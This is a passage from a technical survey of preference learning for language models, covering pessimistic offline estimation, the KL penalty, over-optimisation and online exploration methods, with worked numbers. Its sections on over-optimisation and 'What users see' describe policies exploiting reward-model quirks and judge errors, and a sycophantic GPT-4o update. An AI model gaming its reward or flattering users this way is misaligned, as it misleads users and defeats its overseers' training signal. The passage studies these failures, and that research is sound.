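| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the fit for large n. Option 2 wins its comparison with option 3 with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the norm bound of 2 allows, because nothing else in the data gives information about that weight. The greedy policy then picks option 1 and loses 1 unit compared with option 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1. They state this for every n above 1, although one step of their proof requires n above 500. As n grows, the expected loss approaches 0.27.

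Meanwhile, the fit looks better as n grows. The comparison that went wrong is one of n, so its contribution to the root-mean-square error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is 0.11 at n = 500.

### The pessimistic rule

For a policy π, let x(π) be the feature vector of the option it picks, averaged over prompts. Zhu and colleagues choose the policy with the highest value of

θ̂ · (x(π) − v) − r · √[(x(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x(π) − v)],

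where r is the confidence radius from the earlier section and v is a fixed reference vector, which can be zero for now. The score is the lowest value that any θ in the confidence set gives the policy. Because the rule penalises the policy's average features and not each answer separately, errors on different prompts can partly cancel.

To see why this works, write J for a policy's true value and Ĵ for its pessimistic score, both relative to v. The loss J(best) − J(chosen) is the sum of three differences:

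[J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(chosen)] + [Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)].

The middle one cannot be positive, because the rule chose the policy with the highest score. Nor can the last one, because Ĵ never exceeds J when the confidence set contains the truth. That leaves the first difference, which is at most 2r times the square root in the formula, evaluated at the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is therefore at most of order

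κ · √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] · coverage term,

where the coverage term is √[(x(best) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x(best) − v)].

The learner thus needs no information about bad options, as long as the data cover the best policy. The same argument applies to any other policy, so the learner does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. A greedy learner has no such guarantee, because the fitted value of the chosen policy can be far above its true value.

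In the example with A, B and C, measured from B, the coverage term is about 1 for A and 10 for C. In the four-option example, option 4 depends only on the second weight, which n − 1 comparisons help to determine, so its coverage term is √(n/(n − 1)). Options 1 and 2 also depend on the first weight, and their coverage terms grow like √n, which cancels the decrease in the radius. The learner avoids both options because of the penalty, and its loss falls at the rate 1/√n.

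Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with n between 10 and 500, running 100 trials at each value of n. The estimation error fell as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee a gap below order Λ · √(d/n) if the coverage term may be as large as Λ. In the hard case there are d/3 prompts, and each has a promising answer that appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of its comparisons. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt to decide whether this answer is slightly better or slightly worse than a well-tested one, too few to detect a difference of order Λ · √(d/n). The upper and lower bounds match in n, d and Λ, but only the upper bound contains κ.

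### Only differences need coverage

The reference vector v matters because the learner can't learn from comparisons how much raters value features that both options share. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both answers, so Σ is zero in that direction and the learner has to add a small λ before inverting it. With v = 0, the coverage term of the first answer is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and about 100 for λ = 0.0001, even if raters have compared the two answers a million times. If v is the second answer's feature vector, subtracting it from the first answer's leaves (0, 1), and the coverage term is at most 1.

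Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as v, but this fails in their four-option example. Option 2 appears in every comparison, so v would be (1, 0, 0). Options 3 and 4 would then carry the large penalty, because a single comparison links them to option 2. The pessimistic rule would always pick option 1 or 2 and lose at least 1 unit, which is more than the greedy policy loses. The theorem still holds, but its bound is uninformative because the coverage term of option 4 is now about √n.

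The vector v therefore sets a default, which the learner abandons only when the data clearly support an alternative. For a language model, a natural choice is the average feature vector of the starting model's answers. The rule then selects the policy that most reliably improves on the starting model, and any features that depend only on the prompt cancel out.

### When greedy choices are safe

If every compared pair keeps a fixed share of the data as n grows, even rare pairs eventually get many comparisons, and lucky wins stop mattering. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) shows that the expected loss then falls exponentially.

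Their algorithm, RL-LOW, needs no pessimism. It converts the win frequency of each compared pair into a utility gap, after clipping frequencies that the known bound on utilities rules out. To estimate the gap between two answers with feature difference z, it combines these measured gaps with weights that reproduce z and keep the variance as small as possible. It then picks the answer with the highest estimate. For large enough n, the expected loss is at most

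exp(−n/(c · H)), where H is the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z / gap²

over all prompts and all wrong answers, z is the feature difference between the wrong answer and the best one, and c depends only on the bound on utilities. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can replace H by a smaller power of H.

With 100 comparisons of A and B for each one of B and C, H is 25.5, determined by the pair A and C. Splitting the comparisons evenly would lower H to 2, so the learner would need about a thirteenth as many comparisons for the same exponent. In the four-option example, the rare pair's share is 1/n, so H is at least n and the exponential never falls, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result.

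The exponential rate is consistent with the general rate of 1/√n. The general rate describes the worst case at each n, where the gaps may be as small as 1/√n. Chen and Tan also prove a worst-case bound of order 1/√n for RL-LOW.

Some datasets cannot support a good choice, however large they are. Chen and Tan show that if the feature difference between two answers is not a combination of the differences that raters compared, there are two sets of weights that produce identical data but require different choices, so no algorithm can make its loss vanish under both. Only new comparisons that cover the missing difference can fix this.

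### The KL penalty as rough pessimism

AI developers rarely compute confidence sets for reward models. They rely instead on the KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a form of pessimism. If the compared answers came from the starting model, raters have often compared the answers that this model often produces. A policy that stays close to the starting model therefore mostly produces answers that the comparisons cover well.

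Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of 49% each to A and B and 2% to C, and the fitted rewards are again 0.99, 0 and 1.63. The earlier formula for the trained policy then gives these results.

| β | KL divergence | Probability of C | Average fitted reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
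| 0.2 | 1.59 | 50% | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.62 | 96% | 1.60 | −0.92 |

As the penalty weakens, the fitted reward keeps rising, but the true utility rises and then falls sharply, a pattern called over-optimisation. With β = 0.5, the penalty limits the loss of true utility but also stops the policy from concentrating on A. If the learner replaces the fitted rewards with the pessimistic values of 0.55, 0 and −3.66, even β = 0.1 is safe, and the policy chooses A more than 99% of the time.

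The KL penalty is a poor substitute for a confidence set because it grows too slowly for rare answers. If the starting model writes an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the starting model. As p falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the divergence rises from 2.3 to 9.2, a factor of 4. But the answer appears in a thousandth as many comparisons, so the standard error of its estimated utility rises by a factor of about 32.

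The penalty also does not depend on the comparisons. At a given β, it is the same after 100 comparisons as after 100,000, and it discourages answers that the starting model rarely gives, even if raters have compared them many times. If the comparisons came from another model, a policy close to the starting model may still produce answers that the comparisons cover poorly.

### A faster rate for an easier goal

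Several papers measure success by the penalised objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Getting within ε of the best value of this objective can take on the order of 1/ε comparisons, whereas it takes on the order of 1/ε² for expected reward alone.

The penalised objective is smooth around its best policy. If the fitted rewards contain errors, the trained policy falls short of the best penalised value by approximately

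(variance of the errors)/(2β),

where the variance is over answers drawn from the best penalised policy. The squared errors shrink like 1/n, so the loss does too. Suppose the starting model gives A and B half each and β = 1. An error of 0.1 in the utility gap then changes the policy's probabilities only slightly and costs about 0.001. A greedy policy either makes the right choice or the wrong one, so the same error can cost it up to 0.1 when the options are nearly tied.

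The two rates do not conflict, because the best penalised policy can still have a much lower plain reward than the best policy. In this example, the penalised policy gives A only 73% of the time, which loses 0.27 units of utility. In general, the loss in plain reward can exceed the penalised loss by up to β · log(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the best answer. Getting within ε of the highest plain reward therefore requires β to shrink in proportion to ε. The penalised goal needs on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons, which then becomes 1/ε².

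Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the transition for learners who observe noisy rewards between 0 and 1. Let M be the number of prompts, times the number of answers per prompt, times the largest factor by which the best penalised policy raises any answer's starting probability. Up to logarithms, the penalised loss is of order

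M/(βn) for β above √(M/n), and √(M/n) for smaller β,

and matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do better. With M = 5,000 and n = 500,000, the change comes at β = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the loss is about 0.01 at β = 1 and about 0.1 at β = 0.1, and reducing β further does not make it any worse.

Ji and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a confidence width from each average reward before applying the usual KL formula. It builds on *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which first proved the 1/ε rate when the data cover only the best penalised policy. That earlier paper also extends the analysis to pairwise comparisons and proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty.

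That dependence disappears for penalties with stronger curvature. Zhao and colleagues prove the 1/ε rate for a class of these penalties without pessimism or any coverage condition. One is the chi-squared divergence. For a policy that always gives an answer with starting probability p, it equals 1/p − 1, while the KL penalty equals log(1/p). At p = 0.0001, the two values are 9,999 and 9.2. The KL penalty's curvature weakens as the policy raises an answer's probability further above its starting value, so the penalty restrains the policy least where there are the least data.

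Pessimism is not strictly necessary with a KL penalty either. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain the 1/ε rate from comparisons using the fitted rewards as they are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can't change any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so it stays close to the data. The same factor multiplies their bound, and it grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

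### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. According to Aouad and colleagues, the true reward at first grew like the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect.

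In the same year, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. Lambert reports that improvements on the first model stopped transferring to the second after about 150,000 training samples.

Aouad and colleagues supply the missing law for data. The earlier form of their limit on the gain was for the case in which every answer is relevant to every prompt. The full limit, which includes the KL divergence, is

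s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2qn)}),

where s is again the standard deviation of the rewards and q is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from KL comes from an inequality that holds for every t > 0, gain ≤ KL/t + ts²/2, with t chosen to make the right side as small as possible. The policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the full bound for large n if raters compare every pair among roughly √(2n) answers.

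The formula suggests increasing the allowed KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. A smaller allowance leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The starting level depends on q, which is unknown. For 300,000 comparisons, the allowance would be 13.3 if every answer were relevant to every prompt, but 6.4 if only one in a thousand were.

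The experiments support the slow growth with n more directly than they support this rule. The slow growth appeared both when the policy picked the best of many samples and when it reweighted them by exp(reward/β). √(log n) also fitted significantly better than log n for the reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the difference was not significant for the smallest model. However, Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find the best stopping point for each dataset. A developer doesn't have the true reward and may stop too early or too late.

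Changing the training method does not remove over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among samples. It can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still rely on the KL penalty as of 2026. He also lists larger policy models, different optimisers and ensembles of reward models as remedies. Of these, ensembles are closest to the pessimistic rule. Developers train several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread, so an answer scores well only if the models agree that it is good. But the models are trained on the same comparisons, so they can all make the same mistake. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues reports that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

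### What users see

Some symptoms are easy to recognise. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model has a quirk that gives them high scores, switch languages mid-answer, or write mathematics that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong result. Raters would have rejected such answers, but the reward model was trained on too few like them. Pessimism, a stronger penalty or more comparisons can each help.

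Other symptoms, such as needless length, a confident tone, constant apologies and flattery, look more like good answers. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce this behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

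Pessimism does not help if raters consistently prefer flattering answers, because the data cover flattery well and the lower confidence bound on its reward is high. Scoring the policy with a second reward model, trained on held-back comparisons, would reveal the repeated tokens but not the flattery. Developers can detect this, or any other bias that raters share, only by checking the answers separately.

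## Collecting comparisons while a language model is being trained

In the earlier example of a fixed dataset, answer C won its only comparison by luck, and the greedy policy then picked it every time. If the developer had kept collecting comparisons, raters would have seen C again and again, and its fitted reward would soon have dropped. The main attraction of collecting comparisons during training, which researchers call online RLHF, is that the policy's mistakes determine which answers raters see next.

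Each round has four steps:

1. The developer draws a prompt and generates two answers.
2. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better answer.
3. The developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The developer adjusts the policy to the new rewards and returns to step 1.

With DPO, steps 3 and 4 become a single update. The main choice is where the two answers come from. Both can come from the current policy, or one can come from the starting model (often called the reference) or from a recent version of the policy. The developer can also generate many candidates and pick two of them.

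### Why a weak opponent teaches so little

A comparison with a much worse answer gives little information because its outcome is nearly certain. The slope of the logistic function falls from 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Suppose the policy has found two promising answers whose rewards differ by 1, and the learner wants to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.5. The learner can compare the two answers directly or compare each with a weak answer from the starting model.

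| Comparison | Win rates | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directly with each other | 73.1% | 20 |
| Each with an answer 5 below the better one | 99.3% and 98.2% | about 1,700 |
| Each with an answer 10 below the better one | 99.995% and 99.988% | about 241,000 |

The number of comparisons grows roughly like exp(R), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier theorems to proofs that bound the error in a predicted win probability and then divide it by the slope of the logistic curve to get the error in the reward. This division introduces κ. R can realistically be large, for example when a question has one correct answer and raters choose it almost every time. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the online method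 XPO in 2024, had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues avoid it by replacing the opponent as the policy improves. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about R intervals and keeps one opponent, called the sampler, throughout each interval. The first sampler is the starting model. An interval works as follows:

1. In each round, the current policy writes one answer, the sampler writes the other, and the judge picks the better one.
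2. The learner updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for exploration. The bonus is the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler.
3. After T rounds, the learner mixes all the interval's policies in equal shares, and this mixture becomes the next sampler.

After the last interval, the mixture is the final policy.

Earlier methods such as XPO used the predicted reward as the bonus. When the bonus is the win rate instead, the learner gains little by exploring answers that might be better than ones that already beat the sampler almost every time. The total shortfall in win rate relative to the best policy is then at most of order √(dT) per interval, up to logarithms and a term for the KL penalty. This bound has no factor of exp(R) because the judge's choices measure win rates directly.

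A small shortfall in win rate can still mean a large loss of reward. A policy whose reward is 5 higher than a weak sampler's wins 99.3% of the time, so even a perfect policy could gain less than one percentage point. The key lemma shows that this problem disappears once the sampler is good. If an answer's reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, its loss of reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. For example, an answer with a reward 1 higher than the sampler's wins 73.1% of the time and one with a reward 5 higher wins 99.3%, so the difference of 4 in reward changes the win rate by 26 percentage points.

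A good sampler can be found without exponentially many comparisons. The best policy would win nearly every comparison against a poor sampler, so a policy with a small shortfall must also win far more than half. Such a policy is therefore better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. Each interval improves the sampler by about this amount, so about R intervals are enough.

Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO gets within ε of the highest reward with a number of comparisons of order

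d · R⁷ · log N / ε²,

up to logarithms, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor R⁷ is large too. Dividing a win-rate error by the slope gives a requirement that grows like exp(2R), which is smaller than R⁷ at R = 5 but about 49 times larger at R = 10. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d features, whereas in the usual linear model the rewards are linear and the sigmoid bends the probabilities. An appendix replaces this assumption with a more general measure of complexity. Finally, the weight β on the KL penalty has to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the theorem is about plain reward with almost no penalty.

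The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran for three rounds of data collection. A reward model of similar size supplied the preferences. To save computation, Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the bonus that requires new answers from the policy during each update. The remaining part lowers the probability of the sampler's answers.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, other judge | MT-Bench |
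|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

The judge that provided the training labels also produced the results in the first two columns, where SE-POPO leads plain online DPO by about one point. The lead is larger on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that corrects for answer length. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than online DPO's. Chen and colleagues did not vary R or count how many labels each method needed to reach a given quality, so the experiments do not test the theorem's main claim.

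A separate experiment with online DPO tests the idea behind it more directly. When both answers came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one answer came from the starting model, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards barely changed. A developer can detect this problem by tracking how often the policy beats its opponent during data collection. At a win rate of 95%, the slope of the logistic curve is about a fifth of its maximum, which is a good reason to switch to a stronger opponent.

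*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures regret in win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

### How optimism can go wrong

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the exponential factors in earlier theorems reflect how some optimistic methods actually perform, rather than a weakness of the proofs. They construct two cases, each with one prompt and three answers, and measure regret in penalised reward.

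In the first case, VPO samples both answers from the current policy and is optimistic about how far that policy's reward could exceed that of a fixed comparison policy. There are three possible answers, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The starting model produces each a third of the time, while the comparison policy mostly produces the good one. If the good answer doesn't appear in the first round, the most optimistic fit assigns it the lowest possible reward and assigns one of the bad answers the highest. The policy then almost never produces the good answer, so VPO keeps comparing the two bad ones, which gives no information about the good one.

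With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least half a unit per round from the second round until round exp(R/β)/2, so its regret grows linearly over this period. With R = 1, the period lasts about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 243 million for β = 0.05.

An obvious fix is to take the second answer from the comparison policy itself, but this can fail. Li and Yan describe XPO and a similar method, SELM, as doing this with the starting model. In their second case, three answers have rewards 0, R and R − 2, and the starting model nearly always gives the worst one. Both of the others beat it almost every time, so the learner cannot determine which of them is better.

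Suppose R = 10, β = 1, and the starting model produces each of the two better answers once in 10,000 attempts. As long as no upset occurs, the optimistic fit assigns both answers a reward of 10. The policy then produces them equally often and loses 0.38 per round. The theorem's guarantee is weaker but covers every choice of the optimism bonus. With probability at least 1/64, the loss is at least 0.01 in every round up to round 10,000. Optimism isn't the only cause, since a greedy learner that had tried both answers would also assign them the maximum reward, which best fits a record of only wins.

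Li and Yan's alternative compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its optimism is about improvement over the latest policy, so the opponent gets better along with the learner. The regret is at most of order

T^{(β+1)/(β+2)}

times a polynomial in R, the number of answers and log T. A further factor measures how badly the starting model disagrees with people, but it is mild when β is small. The exponent is 1/2 at β = 0 and 2/3 at β = 1. At β = 0.02, close to the best values that OpenAI found for InstructGPT, it is 0.505.

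Li and Yan's method and SE-POPO both use an improving opponent, but SE-POPO changes it once per interval and Li and Yan's method changes it every round. Li and Yan's theorem covers a single prompt and treats each answer's reward as unrelated to the others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token answers, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of answers is not useful for language models without further structure. Li and Yan's paper has no experiments.

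### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Wu and colleagues, whose result for fixed datasets appeared in the previous section, also prove that a learner who collects comparisons online may not need optimism. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model. The learner then refits the rewards by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the penalty, with no exploration bonus. This method is called greedy because it treats the fitted rewards as correct, although its policy is still random.

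The KL penalty keeps the answers varied without a bonus. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy can raise or lower an answer's probability under the starting model by at most a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that the starting model gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%, however low its fitted reward. The learner therefore keeps trying that answer, and if early comparisons make a good answer look bad, later ones will eventually correct the estimate.

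Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof that this leads to logarithmic regret:

- **The loss is quadratic in the error.** As with a fixed dataset, small errors cost very little. The penalised loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the fitted rewards.
- **Old data remain relevant.** No two policies that the learner might use can differ by more than a factor of exp(2/β) in the probability of any answer. The earlier answers therefore cover whatever the current policy produces, and the mean squared error falls like exp(2/β)/t.
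- **The losses add up slowly.** The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. Over a million rounds it is 14.4, while √T is 1,000.

The regret is of order (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T, apart from one more logarithmic factor and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Wu and colleagues' version has the eluder dimension in place of log T. Their theorem states the constant as exp(1/β), but Wang and colleagues followed the proof through and found that it is also (1/β) · exp(2/β).

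| β | Smallest share of its starting probability that an answer can keep | (1/β) · exp(2/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 109 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.9 billion |

At β = 0.1 the guarantee is uninformative for any realistic amount of data, because a policy can never lose more than 2 units per round and the bound falls below 2 only after tens of billions of rounds. The reward scale matters just as much. If rewards span a range of R instead of 1, the exponent becomes 2R/β, and the sigmoid's slope adds another factor that grows exponentially with R. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, that factor is just a constant.

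Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic method for comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, where d is the eluder dimension. If d is taken to be the number of features, then with 2,048 features and 100,000 rounds, the greedy bound is smaller when β is above about 0.39. Below that, the exponential factor in the greedy bound makes it larger than the optimistic one.

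Their simulation, which had three prompts, three answers and observed rewards instead of comparisons, followed this pattern. Over 5,000 rounds, the greedy learner had much lower regret than the optimistic one when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when the penalty was weak. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with β = 1, the greedy learner's regret was similar but slightly higher. Results at this scale depend on the size of the bonus the optimistic method uses.

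### Do these results conflict?

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) adds another measure of success, the loss from the reward model's top choice alone. This measure suits a developer who uses the reward model only to select the best of several answers. Logarithmic regret instead describes how quickly the learner finds the whole penalised policy, including the right probabilities for answers that are not the best. Kang proves that the total loss from the top choice stays bounded however long greedy training continues. The proof assumes that the best answer to every prompt is better than all others by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for free text, where changing one comma produces a new answer of almost the same quality.

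The table compares the results, with R for the reward range.

| Result | Goal | Main assumptions | Rate | Dependence on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | Plain reward of the final policy | Win probabilities linear in d features; almost no KL penalty | d/ε² comparisons | R⁷ |
| Failure of VPO (Li and Yan) | Penalised reward during learning | One prompt, three answers | Loss of at least 0.5 per round | Lasts exp(R/β)/2 rounds |
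| Failure with a fixed opponent (Li and Yan) | Penalised reward during learning | One prompt, three answers, poor starting model | Loss of at least 0.01 per round | Can last exp(R)/2 rounds |
| Improving opponent (Li and Yan) | Penalised reward during learning | One prompt, limited number of answers | T^{(β+1)/(β+2)} | Polynomial |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Penalised reward during learning | True reward function is among the candidates | Powers of log T | At least exp(2R/β) |
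| Greedy sampling (Kang) | Reward of the top-ranked answer | Best answer is ahead by a fixed margin | Total loss stays bounded | Not given explicitly |

The results on the fixed opponent seem to conflict most sharply, but they describe different stages of learning. Li and Yan show that comparing with the starting model can give regret proportional to T, while Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for a method that makes this comparison. In the example with R = 10 and β = 1, regret grows linearly for 10,000 rounds, while the logarithmic bound has a constant of at least exp(20), or about 485 million. The bound therefore allows linear regret over that whole period and becomes informative only much later.

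Greedy sampling suits a developer who wants a strong KL penalty anyway, while SE-POPO suits one who wants nearly the highest reward before any KL penalty is subtracted. Reaching that reward may require moving far from the starting model.

Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors from penalised regret must slow the rate in T, with an exponent that depends on β, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound.

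### How many labels does exploration save?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have measured the savings since 2024. The first study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024), trained only a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers and the learner chose two for comparison. A larger reward model built on Gemini Pro simulated the rater, drawing choices from the Bradley-Terry model. To measure quality, the simulated rater compared the learner's highest-scoring answer out of 100 new ones with an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

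The learner estimated its uncertainty with ten small networks, which started from different random weights and could therefore disagree. The study compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- **Passive:** take two random answers.
- **Boltzmann:** favour answers with high predicted rewards, ignoring uncertainty.
- **Infomax:** take the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.
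- **Double Thompson sampling:** pick one network at random and take its favourite answer, then do the same again until the second answer is different.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the performance of passive selection at 30,000 comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it also selects answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that at least one network scores highest.

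In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model as well, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 answers, and the learner used the infomax rule to select the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. The learner updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

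With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. That projection extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured tenfold gain.

Infomax underperformed in 2024 but worked well in 2026. One likely reason is that the later policy kept improving, so fewer of its candidates were poor and the rule wasted fewer questions on them. The rule also avoids pairs with a nearly certain winner, even if the size of the reward gap is very uncertain, because the variance of a win probability is roughly the squared slope of the logistic curve times the variance of the predicted gap, and the slope is close to zero for such pairs.

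In earlier online methods, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. The policy update raises an answer's probability in proportion to its predicted win probability minus 1/2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, an "affirmative nudge" that prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. Their KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions rather than towards the starting model. The policy can therefore drift without limit from the starting model, and the theorems on greedy sampling do not apply to it.

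Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection over random pairs from the current policy, a baseline that already had the advantage of online data. Asghari and colleagues instead compared against pairs from the starting model, so their tenfold figure combines the benefits of online data and of choosing pairs well. The selection rules also differed, since Oh and colleagues' rule favoured lopsided pairs.

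| Study | Model | Source of labels | Compared with | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, best of 100 answers | Simulated, Gemini Pro | Random pairs from the same model | About 90% at 30,000 labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Simulated, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Offline RLHF | Over 90% at 200,000 labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion | Simulated, several judges including GPT-5 | Random pairs from the current policy | No consistent saving |
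| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Simulated, 8-billion reward model | Online DPO and XPO | Not measured |

In all four studies, a model supplied the labels, and the same judge usually also measured the result. This can be misleading. Oh and colleagues found that, with a weak judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons with their starting model while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. A method that needs fewer labels to raise a policy's win rate under a judge may also need fewer to exploit the judge's errors.

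The DeepMind studies also provide little evidence about very large reward differences. In the 2024 study, the simulated rater gave the same answer to a repeated question 62% of the time on average. If all pairs were equally hard, the better answer would win 74.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. The slope of the logistic curve at that gap is 0.19, so the savings came mostly from choosing well among fairly close pairs rather than from avoiding the exponential factor.

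Whether exploration is worth the extra computation depends on how much work each label takes. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, but their method generates 16 answers per prompt instead of two. When a program or a small model supplies the labels, random pairs from the current policy may well take less computation overall. When people need seven minutes per comparison, as in the earlier study of long answers, avoiding 180,000 comparisons would save about 21,000 hours of work.

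## Checking whether people choose as the logit model says

Every guarantee so far assumes that people choose as the logit model says. If they don't, the estimated utilities usually still converge, but to those whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the questions asked. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The paper cites results by Huber and White that maximum likelihood estimates are still approximately normal around this limit in large samples. The "sandwich" covariance matrix, which also corrected the error bars for rank-breaking, then gives correct standard errors.

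The sandwich variance estimator corrects the width of a confidence interval but not its centre. With more data, the interval shrinks around the value to which the utility estimate converges. If that value differs from the true utility, the interval eventually excludes the true utility.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose people offered A and B choose each half the time. The learner adds B′, a copy of B with a few words changed. The people who liked B split evenly between B and B′, so the choices are 50% A, 25% B and 25% B′. Under the logit model, odds of 2 to 1 mean that A's utility is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above B's, so the fitted model predicts that A would win 67% of comparisons with B alone, when it actually wins 50%.

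If the two copies share one fitted utility, the standard error of the estimated gap after n questions is 2/√n. With 25 questions, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 1.48 and contains the true gap of zero. The interval excludes zero with 100 questions, when it runs from 0.30 to 1.09, and with 10,000, when it runs from 0.65 to 0.73.

Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music as the near-copies, and later authors retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites evidence that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, also changes people's choice ratios.

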